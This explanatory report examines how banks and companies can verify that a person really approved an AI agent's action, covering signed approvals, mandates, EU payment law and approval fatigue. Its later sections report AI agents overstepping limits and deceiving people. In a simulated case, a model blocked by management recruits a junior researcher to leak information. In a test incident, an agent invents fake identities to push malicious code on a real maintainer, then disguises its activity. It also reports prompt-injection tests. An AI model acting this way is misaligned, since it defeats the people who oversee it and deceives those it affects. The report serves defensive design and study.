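
### Proof that some person is there

Proof of personhood might be an easier way to tell people from agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, after a check that is at least partly offline, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. The holder uses a different pseudonym on each service. A social network could use such credentials to stop one person from running a thousand accounts.

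A personhood credential hides who its holder is, but a bank must know that a particular clerk gave the approval. The credential also does not show that the holder performed a particular act. Adler and colleagues count it as a benefit that people could use the credentials to vouch for their AI assistants. They also acknowledge that a holder might sign up for a service and then hand the account to an AI system, which the service might struggle to notice.

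Later designs also allow delegation. Porcelli builds on the EU's digital identity wallet, in which each member state gives each resident a unique digital identity record. An issuer checks the record and supplies a limited number of anonymous tokens, and the person's browser spends one at each site. Porcelli explicitly requires that people be able to let a program use their tokens, so a site learns only that somebody vouches for its visitor. Some people even rent out their credentials, as happened on Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time.

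The best-known system, World, scans people's irises and, by its own count, has verified about 18 million people. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets them delegate their World ID to an agent. A shop can then tell that the agent acts for a unique person, but not whether that person knows about the purchase.

World also offers a tool for approving agents' actions. Breckenridge and colleagues find that it provides neither guarantee, because the agent writes the description the person sees and the proof does not cover that text. In addition, the default confirmation is a tap on the screen, which software can imitate. Under a draft specification, the app would use a hardware-held key to sign a record of whether the person passed a biometric check. If services required that record, the app could provide the strong guarantee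 for actions registered in advance.

*A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) checks for a live person at the moment of signing. A phone's motion sensors detect the tiny movements of a human hand, and the phone's secure hardware signs a file only if the check succeeds. The check wrongly accepted a non-human source in 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android phones and in none of 40,000 on iPhones. Gharib and colleagues say the signature does not establish who the person was, whether they had authority or what the file means. Because the sensors work passively, a clerk holding the phone to read the news might also satisfy the check. Passing it is therefore good evidence that an approval was not fully automated, but weak evidence that the clerk agreed to it.

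### Enrolling a phone and approving the €480,000

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that ordinary devices can meet the theorem's conditions. It runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. The core of each app is only about 150 lines of code, and the service takes about 1,000 more. Suppose the bank adopts it and the clerk has an Android phone.

Enrolment would go as follows:

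1. The bank sends a fresh random challenge through the clerk's browser to the phone.
2. The phone generates a pair of keys in its secure hardware, which never releases the private key.
3. The phone returns the public key with a chain of certificates that leads back to Google. The certificates identify the app that created the key and confirm that every use requires a fingerprint or face scan.
4. Google separately confirms that the phone is a certified model with an unmodified operating system, and that the app is genuine.
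5. The bank checks that all this evidence matches its challenge, then stores the public key under the clerk's name.

An agent that generates a key in ordinary software fails at the third step because it has no valid certificates. If it reuses evidence from an earlier enrolment, the challenge does not match.

The procedure does not by itself prove that the phone belongs to the clerk. A criminal who controls the agent could enrol their own genuine phone through the clerk's browser, and all the evidence about the hardware would still be correct. To link the phone to the clerk, Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using a session that the clerk opened before the agent had control of the computer, or having the phone collect biometric information that the bank can check. A visit to a branch would also work.

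Some weeks later the agent prepares the €480,000 payment:

1. The bank writes a message with the payee, the account number, the amount and a unique payment number, so that nobody can use the approval twice.
2. The message travels through the browser to the phone.
3. Countersign displays the message, blocks other apps from drawing over it and checks that nothing covers its window.
4. The clerk reads the message and touches the fingerprint sensor, which unlocks the key for one signature.
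5. The phone signs the exact text on the screen and sends the signature back through the browser, with a fresh confirmation from Google that the phone and app are intact.
6. The bank checks the signature against the message it wrote.

The manager then does the same on a separately enrolled phone. In the theorem's terms, the certificates make the channel from the phone to the bank authentic, and the trusted display and fingerprint sensor together make the channel from the clerk to the phone authentic.

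The agent can read everything that passes through the browser, but it cannot produce the signature. If it changes the account number on the way to the phone, the clerk sees the changed number. If the clerk approves anyway, the signature covers the altered text, so the bank rejects it. But if the agent entered a fraudster's account number at the start, the phone displays that number correctly and every check succeeds. Only a clerk who compares the number with reliable supplier records can catch the error.

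### Dependence on phone makers, and what happens when a phone is lost

On a phone, all of this evidence depends on Google or Apple. The bank has to trust their certificates, and the phone has to reach their servers when it needs new ones. A Ledger wallet depends on its manufacturer's certificate only during set-up, but each approver needs an extra device.

Attestation also describes a phone's state at only one moment. If an attacker takes over the operating system after enrolment, the original certificates remain valid. Countersign requests a fresh confirmation from Google at every approval. But Android checks its system software only when the phone starts, so an attack since the last restart could go unnoticed.

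The evidence from iPhones is weaker. Apple confirms that the app and the device are genuine, but not that the owner has left the operating system's protections in place. Apple's attested keys also cannot require a face or fingerprint scan, so Countersign creates a second key that does and uses the attested key to certify it. The bank then has to rely on the app's report that the second key requires the scan. Apple issues its attestation only once, so the bank cannot repeat the check at each approval, and an attack after enrolment could go unnoticed.

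Android once had a better solution to the display problem. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, a small protected system on the phone displayed the request and could confirm the user's approval even if an attacker had compromised Android itself. Google has since deprecated the feature because every manufacturer had to maintain its own display code and few app developers used it, according to the developers' note reproduced in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*. The developers acknowledge that the more common alternative, keys that require the user to authenticate, is less secure. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring such a display back. Demand may be higher now that more people have agents that can read and tap their screens.

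Countersign deliberately has no backup for its keys, because a clerk who can restore a key elsewhere can also give it to an agent. A clerk who loses the phone must therefore enrol another, and an urgent payment may have to wait. Companies will be tempted to allow an emailed code in the meantime, but an agent with access to the clerk's email could then report the phone lost and use the code to approve the payment.

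The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot alter the service that relies on the approval. An outside bank normally meets this condition, but a company's own workflow server may not if the agent has administrator rights on it and can change the approval record directly. Breckenridge and colleagues leave open how to extend the guarantee to such systems, a task that would begin with isolating the service from the agent.

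None of these devices shows that the clerk read or understood the message, because touching the device without looking produces the same signature as touching it after ten minutes of checking.

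## Proving what the person approved

The bank needs proof that the clerk approved something and that the payment it received is the one the clerk saw. A real approval is mismatched if the two payments differ, either because the screen described the wrong payment from the start or because someone changed the payment after the clerk approved it.

Security engineers guard against false screens with a rule called "what you see is what you sign", which requires the screen to display exactly what the signature covers. Kodathala and colleagues point out that this fails whenever a party who benefits from a mismatch controls the display. This is common with AI agents, because the agent usually controls the chat window or terminal in which the person reads and answers the request.

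### Three signers and a false screen

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 depended on a mismatch between what the signers saw and what they signed. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* puts the loss at $1.5 billion and calls it the largest single-day hack to date. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which is storage disconnected from the internet. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that at least three signers had to approve any transaction, using a web interface from an outside company, Safe. The signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

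Investigators traced the false display to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, according to NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call?*. No AI agent is known to have been involved, but an agent that can write in a clerk's browser could change what the clerk reads in much the same way.

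The right people signed with their own keys, so checking who signed, or whether they signed, would have found nothing wrong. A fourth signer reading the same screen would probably have approved too.

The signers also had a hardware wallet with its own display, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they approved without verifying the full details there. That puts some of the blame on the signers, though a second screen helps only if it describes the action in terms a person can check. Most people can compare an amount and an account number, but far fewer can recognise a change to the program that controls a wallet.

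### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

EU law already requires banks to tie a payment's approval to its amount and payee. This rule, called dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, among the security measures for strong customer authentication. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that approves the payment must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. Any change to either invalidates the code. A code for €480,000 to one account therefore cannot approve €480,001, or the same sum to another account.

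The preamble allows the code to be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). Article 5 also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display to the payer throughout the process. A bank would have trouble proving that it does this if it displays the payment only in a browser where an agent can alter the page.

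Approving many payments in one batch is a weak point because the code must be specific only to the total and the listed payees. If someone moved €100,000 from one listed payee to another, neither would change, so the code could still match. The general duty to protect the amount of each transaction should cover such a change, but the batch rule alone does not. According to a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, a batch may contain thousands of different account numbers. No clerk will read them all, even if the bank links every one to the code.

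Dynamic linking also covers only payments, and only the amount and payee of each. An agent that sends an email or deletes files can do harm through other details.

### Binding an approval to one action

Action binding extends the idea to anything an agent might do. Kodathala and colleagues built a system for it called ASU (Agent Step-Up). Its central part is a gateway, a separate server that the agent cannot alter and through which every consequential action must pass. It works as follows:

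1. The agent asks to use a tool, for example to make a payment, and supplies the details.
2. The gateway rewrites the request as a fixed description, Δ, which includes every detail, the user, the session and an expiry time. A standard format ensures that two ways of writing the same order produce the same description.
3. The gateway computes a digest, h = H(Δ), where H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one.
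4. The gateway draws a request card from Δ and displays it on the person's phone.
5. If the person agrees, the phone signs a message that commits to h and to the number of this approval.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the Δ it stored earlier.

If any action Δ′ runs under this approval, then H(Δ′) = h, so Δ′ must be the description the gateway used to draw the card. An agent that comes back with different details is refused because their digest does not match h.

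Without the single-use rule, one approval could pay the same invoice twice. An expiry time reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that the agent will hold an approval back until circumstances have changed. Binding would not have stopped the transfer that Deng and colleagues saw go through after its reserve was gone, because the transfer had not changed. The system would have had to check the reserve again just before paying.

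The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a request and about as long to verify an approval, so almost all the delay comes from the person reading the card.

A bound approval still does not show what the bank did with it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The receipt contains digests of the request and the response, along with the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. An auditor with the original order could check the clerk's approval and the bank's receipt against it without relying on the agent's logs. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

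### What the clerk should see

In ASU, different actions must always produce visibly different cards. The card names every recipient in its title, flags invisible characters, and marks new recipients. It puts labels the agent invented in a separate section. If it includes the agent's explanation, it collapses the explanation and marks it as untrusted.

A card on these lines for the €480,000, with an invented supplier, might contain the following:

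| Line on the card | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €480,000.00 | The order the bank will execute |
| Payee | Alder Components GmbH | The same order |
| Account | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 | The same order |
| Warning | Your company has never paid this account before | The bank's payment history |
| Reference | Invoice 20417 | The same order |
| Validity | One payment, until 15:40 today | The bank |
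| Approvals | Two needed: finance clerk and finance manager | The bank's record of the company's rules |
| Agent's explanation | Folded away, marked "written by the agent, not checked" | The agent |

The warning is probably the most useful line. Few clerks know a supplier's 22-character account number by heart, but most would wonder why a longtime supplier has a new one. The agent may have typed the payee's name, so the name doesn't prove where the money will go unless the bank has checked that the account belongs to Alder Components.

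### Tests with modelled approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 cases from AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with text planted to divert the agent. No people took part, and the approvers were language models or simple programs that imitated a person. The results therefore show what a card makes it possible to notice, but not how often people would notice it.

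Binding an approval to the exact action worked as the mathematics predicts. Changes made after the approval always succeeded when the approval did not name the exact action, but never succeeded against ASU.

The benefit of trusted cards depended on the approver and on whether the agent's explanation was shown. The cards cut the rate of successful attacks from 54% to 3% when a simulated approver compared the card with the task and never made a mistake. The system's policy allowed all of the remaining 3% without asking anyone. When the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the rate was 54% with or without the card. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%. On this evidence, a bank would be safer leaving the agent's explanation off the card.

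The tests are also relevant to the EU rule. When the approver sometimes missed details and the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded with a card showing only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% with the full card. Many of the tasks involved emails and files, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary payments.

Some companies already let a language model approve agents' actions. In one test, fifteen models from nine vendors judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. They caught 30% of the harmful requests from the agent's description alone and 98% from the trusted card, and every model improved. With the card, they did worst, at 88%, when one detail was wrong but plausible, as a fraudster's account number would be on an otherwise normal invoice.

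The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals were objections to placeholder text, which many of the requests contained in place of a real message. Without those objections, the figure would be about 2%. Placeholders cannot explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss.

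The phone gave the same result as a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But no test included an attacker who had taken over the computer's display. Unlike the confirmation on the computer, the phone also produces a signature that outsiders can check.

### Mandates: approving in advance

Asking for approval of every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Instead, a person can sign a mandate that states what the agent may do without asking again.

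The most developed version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles purchases. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, its specification, uses a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how the user pays. A digest of the merchant's signed offer links the two mandates. The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that must be run by ordinary software and not by a language model.

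If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign an approval for exactly that purchase, which AP2's *Agent Authorization* calls a closed mandate. If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate, which sets limits and names the agent's key. The agent later finds a purchase within those limits and signs the closed mandate itself. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits. If they do not recognise a type of limit, the check fails, and they can ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

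AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar method. A merchant who is unsure whether an offer fits can require the user to return and confirm. Open mandates can limit the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and the number of repeats. They should expire as soon as the task allows, and one of the sample mandates lasts an hour.

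The first version covers mainly card payments, but the same model would suit the company's invoices. The manager could sign an open mandate letting the agent pay three named suppliers up to €20,000 at a time and €60,000 a month in total. The €480,000 payment would exceed both limits and need new approval. The monthly limit matters as much as the limit on each payment, because an agent could otherwise split a large invoice into small payments.

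A budget works only if someone reliable keeps count. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a single-purchase mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but it doesn't require payment companies to refuse a second use, only permits them to. This is weak by AP2's own standards, since its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. A bank would be safer keeping its own running total. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

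Mandates would have stopped the agent from buying the shirt against its user's instructions. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shops, requires a retailer to refuse any order without a mandate if the retailer and the agent's platform have agreed to use them. The user who said "don't buy" would not have signed a mandate, so the order would have failed.

Who signs a mandate also affects how much it proves. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign after obtaining the user's consent on the provider's own trusted surface, so the merchant relies on the provider's word that the user consented. In a dispute between the user and the provider, that mandate is little more than the provider's own account of what happened.

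### What still needs fresh approval

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator applies mandates to work beyond shopping, such as changing code or running cloud services. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that always need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. For example, an agent might read and edit code freely but need a person's approval each time it publishes a software package. The approver signs the mandate's digest once, and later signs a separate digest for each action that needs fresh approval.

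Every signed request from the agent carries two markers. One records that the action is within the mandate. The other records whether a person approved that specific action, and if so, the request includes the person's signature. At Bashi, nobody could tell which of 71 approvals the technical lead had decided personally. These markers would have shown which ones, as long as the agents could not use the lead's passkey.

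An agent may pass work to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and only with equal or narrower limits. A limit in the mandate therefore cannot become weaker as agents pass work along, the way OpenAI's instruction about the monitor did. This rule protects only limits that a computer can check. Somebody would need to turn an instruction like "Confirm the account by telephone first" into a required step.

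An open mandate does not satisfy a rule that a person must approve each payment above €100,000. It proves that the manager agreed to certain limits, but the manager never saw the individual payment. Companies may be tempted to treat the manager's signature on the mandate as approval of the payment too.

Advance permission also makes the approver's care matter more. ASU lets a person tick "allow similar" on a card, which creates a small mandate. In one test scenario, offering this option cut successful attacks from 20% to zero when the simulated approver was attentive but fallible. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval covered everything that followed.

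The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that Google had contributed AP2 to its standards work and that Mastercard had contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people give and delegate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today.

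### From a signature to an intention

"Verifiable intent" promises more than a signature can deliver. A valid signature proves that a key signed a digest. To get from there to what the clerk intended, the bank has to make several further assumptions:

| What the bank wants to conclude | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The clerk's key signed this order | Nobody else enrolled a key in the clerk's name |
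| The clerk's screen displayed this order | The software that drew the card was honest |
| The clerk agreed to this order | The clerk decided from the card and not from the agent's explanation |
| The clerk intended the result | The clerk knew the facts that mattered and judged them freely |

Kodathala and colleagues examined the first three assumptions with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack that breaks it. With all three in place, Tamarin proved that a valid signature implies the person approved the action. When they removed any one of them, it found an attack. Even when the approver believed the agent's false explanation, the signature still correctly proved that the key had signed the real order, so a judge who looked only at the signature could not tell that the person had never agreed to that order.

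The second assumption is easy to overlook because a passkey, like a security key without a screen, does not display what it signs. A web page could show one card while the passkey signs for another. AP2 relies on the trusted surface to prevent this. In one of its sample requests, for a $150 rabbit, the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate are separate items, so the trusted surface has to make sure they agree. AP2 states that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but this is true only if the trusted surface made sure the text and the mandate agreed.

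The second assumption failed at Bybit. In the fake invoice case, the first three can all hold, because the card correctly displays the fraudster's account. The clerk intended to pay a supplier for goods, but whether the payment does that depends on facts that are not in the payment order. Action binding then ensures that the money reaches the fraudster's account.

Mandates have the same limit. AP2 acknowledges that an agent may still choose badly and is designed only to cap the damage. Kodathala and colleagues also cite an analysis of AP2 arguing that valid signatures on a mandate do not guarantee that the purchase is what the user wanted.

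A bank or company can narrow the gap by adding facts from sources the agent cannot alter, such as whether the invoice matches a purchase order or whether the company has already paid it. Each fact gives the clerk another chance to notice a problem, but it also makes the card longer, and the clerk may have sixty to read that day.

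## Approvals obtained by fatigue, persuasion or deception

A clerk who has to read sixty request cards in a day can approve a fraudulent payment even if every card is accurate. The approval is genuine and matches the payment the bank received, but it is a pressured approval if fatigue, persuasion or deception removed or distorted the clerk's judgement.

Habituation is the loss of attention that comes from seeing the same kind of request repeatedly, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In honest persuasion, the agent gives true and relevant reasons to approve. In deception, it gives false reasons or omits a fact that would change how the approver sees the request. False social proof is a form of deception in which invented colleagues, users or experts appear to support the request.

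Honest persuasion is the hardest of these to classify. A good request contains reasons, and an approver who weighs and accepts them has exercised judgement. But persuasion can become pressure, even when every statement is true, if it works through something other than the merits of the action. For example, the agent might supply more information than the approver can check before a deadline, or hint that refusing will harm them personally. One workable test is whether the approver would have agreed with enough time and full knowledge of how the agent had built its case.

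### Which pressures undo consent

Contract law protects people far more against lies than against tiredness. Suppose the clerk's approval also commits the company to buy the goods on the invoice.

| Pressure | Example | Can the company cancel the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The clerk approves the sixtieth request without reading it | No |
| Honest persuasion | The agent correctly explains that the supplier gives a discount for ordering today | No |
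| Deception | The agent writes that it has checked the supplier's references, but it has not | Yes, if the supplier was behind the lie or knew of it; usually not otherwise |
| False social proof | The agent adds invented messages in which two colleagues vouch for the supplier | The same as for deception, if the messages affected the decision |

A person who signs without reading is generally bound. In the classic English case, L'Estrange v Graucob (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print.

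Even deception usually makes a contract only voidable, meaning that it stands until the deceived party cancels it. English and American courts treat a contract as void, meaning that it never existed, mainly when someone misled the signer about the very nature of the document and the signer was not careless. An approval given on a screen that displayed a different action comes closer to that case than an approval given under pressure.

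Whether a deceived person can cancel a contract also depends on who lied. If the lie came from a third party, German law allows cancellation only if the other side knew of the deceit or should have known. English law has a similar rule. If the company's own agent invented the reference check, an honest supplier would normally keep its contract.

In Philipp v Barclays Bank (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to hold back a payment the customer had clearly instructed it to make, even though the instruction resulted from fraud. Britain has since introduced a separate scheme that refunds some victims of such fraud, but it does not treat their instructions as invalid.

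An approval given without reading the request can therefore bind a company in contract yet not count as human involvement under the GDPR, as with the reviewer who routinely confirms rejections.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The most direct evidence on habituation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the tests behind the change.

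Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had blocked. By these figures, 110 commands, about one in ten, would have got past both.

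Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Habituation would produce this pattern, but testers who clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing of the commands at random. Repetition explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

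Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, users approved 97% of individual permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of the same feature, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Responses to the planted commands are much better evidence because everyone should have refused those commands.

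When the agent presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Users clearly engage more with plans, but they often reject one only because they want the work done differently, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

About 62% of users had also at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that adds more approval requests may therefore get fewer real approvals, because people find ways around them.

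Anthropic commissioned the study and published these findings while defending a product change. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A clerk who might have to explain a lost €480,000 would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers had the advantage of knowing they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudster's account number looks like any other. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

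### Professionals who defer to a machine

Conscientious people approve bad proposals even when they aren't flooded with requests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the images.

Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in fewer than half.

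The mammogram study is closer to an approver's work than the coding study, because qualified people were judging a machine's proposals in their own field with the evidence in front of them. The main difference is that mammograms can be ambiguous. A clerk who checks an account number against a reliable supplier record has an easier task, because the number either matches or it does not. The study supports the AI Act's concern with over-reliance, but it also suggests that telling reviewers about the problem and hiring experienced ones will not solve it.

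### How persuasive an agent can be

An agent that can explain a request for approval can also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

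The size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen in a finance department. The donors had no duty to check anything before giving to a children's charity, and most people already think well of that cause. An approver releasing a company's money has rules to follow and records to consult, and might lose their job over a bad decision.

The reason for the effect probably matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly. Experts they had coached could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A clerk is vulnerable in the same way, because an agent can supply twelve plausible reasons in the time the clerk takes to check one.

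*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case that is hard to class as honest or dishonest persuasion. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Atlas raised the matter with management, who reviewed it and told Atlas to drop it. After the result came out, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

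Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had already been asking about the affair. It sent her the evidence, told her the files might soon disappear, and described how outside researchers were praising the false result. It also said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower and warned her of the risks to her job. When she agreed to act, Atlas drafted a harmless-looking question, which she posted to researchers at other companies.

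Much of what Atlas told Jenny was true within the simulation, and she could have refused. But Atlas decided what she saw and when, and it sought her help because it was blocked from acting on its own. A rule that requires human approval puts every agent in a similar position, because the agent can finish the task only if a person agrees. Another model played Jenny, so the case shows what an agent may try but not whether people would give in. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for failures and could not reliably measure how often this one occurs.

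### Invented supporters for malicious code

In open-source projects, anyone may propose a change, but a maintainer must accept it. People had attacked this rule with false social proof before any AI agent did. For years, one volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Several accounts with little other history complained about his slow progress and pressed him to accept help. He then came to trust a helper, who planted a back door that an engineer discovered in March 2024. Many researchers suspect that the helper and the complainers were working together.

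In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar without being told to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times and later found that ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 19 in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

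In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, apparently to solve its challenge. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly objected to the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

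The maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, distinguishes the case from two others that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, because this agent relied far more on deceiving people than on technical attacks.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty description only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also went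 out of scope in runs with correct instructions.

AISI adds that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, cannot say how likely they are elsewhere, and could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. It reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

One refusal is weak evidence about approvers in general. Maintainers deal with code from strangers and expect some of it to be bad. A clerk has less reason to suspect a request from an agent that the company installed. But an agent in a company would find it harder to invent colleagues, because the clerk can check the staff directory or try to meet them in person.

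AISI has since investigated whether the agent knew it was deceiving a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation up to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue and, separately, asked it about the situation.

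With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training to complete tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

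A company therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated reasoning to reveal an attempt to deceive an approver. The reasoning may contain a bad argument that no real person is involved, rather than a plan to mislead one. Asking the agent whether its request is honest may not help either, since Mythos 5 answered correctly when asked but acted differently.

Across 100 other simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

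### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. Unlike the human oversight duties, this ban already applies, and has done since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Article 5(1)(a) covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, if all of the following are true:

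1. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

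Suppose the clerk's agent writes that it has confirmed the fraudster's account number with the supplier by telephone, although it made no call. Nobody told it to lie. The clerk believes it and approves the €480,000.

The company could dispute the word "purposefully", arguing that only people have purposes and that neither it nor the agent's provider wanted the clerk deceived. But the Act refers to techniques that the *system* deploys, and either an objective or an effect is enough for the second condition. According to the Act's preamble, the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepts that a system can fall under the ban even if it learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

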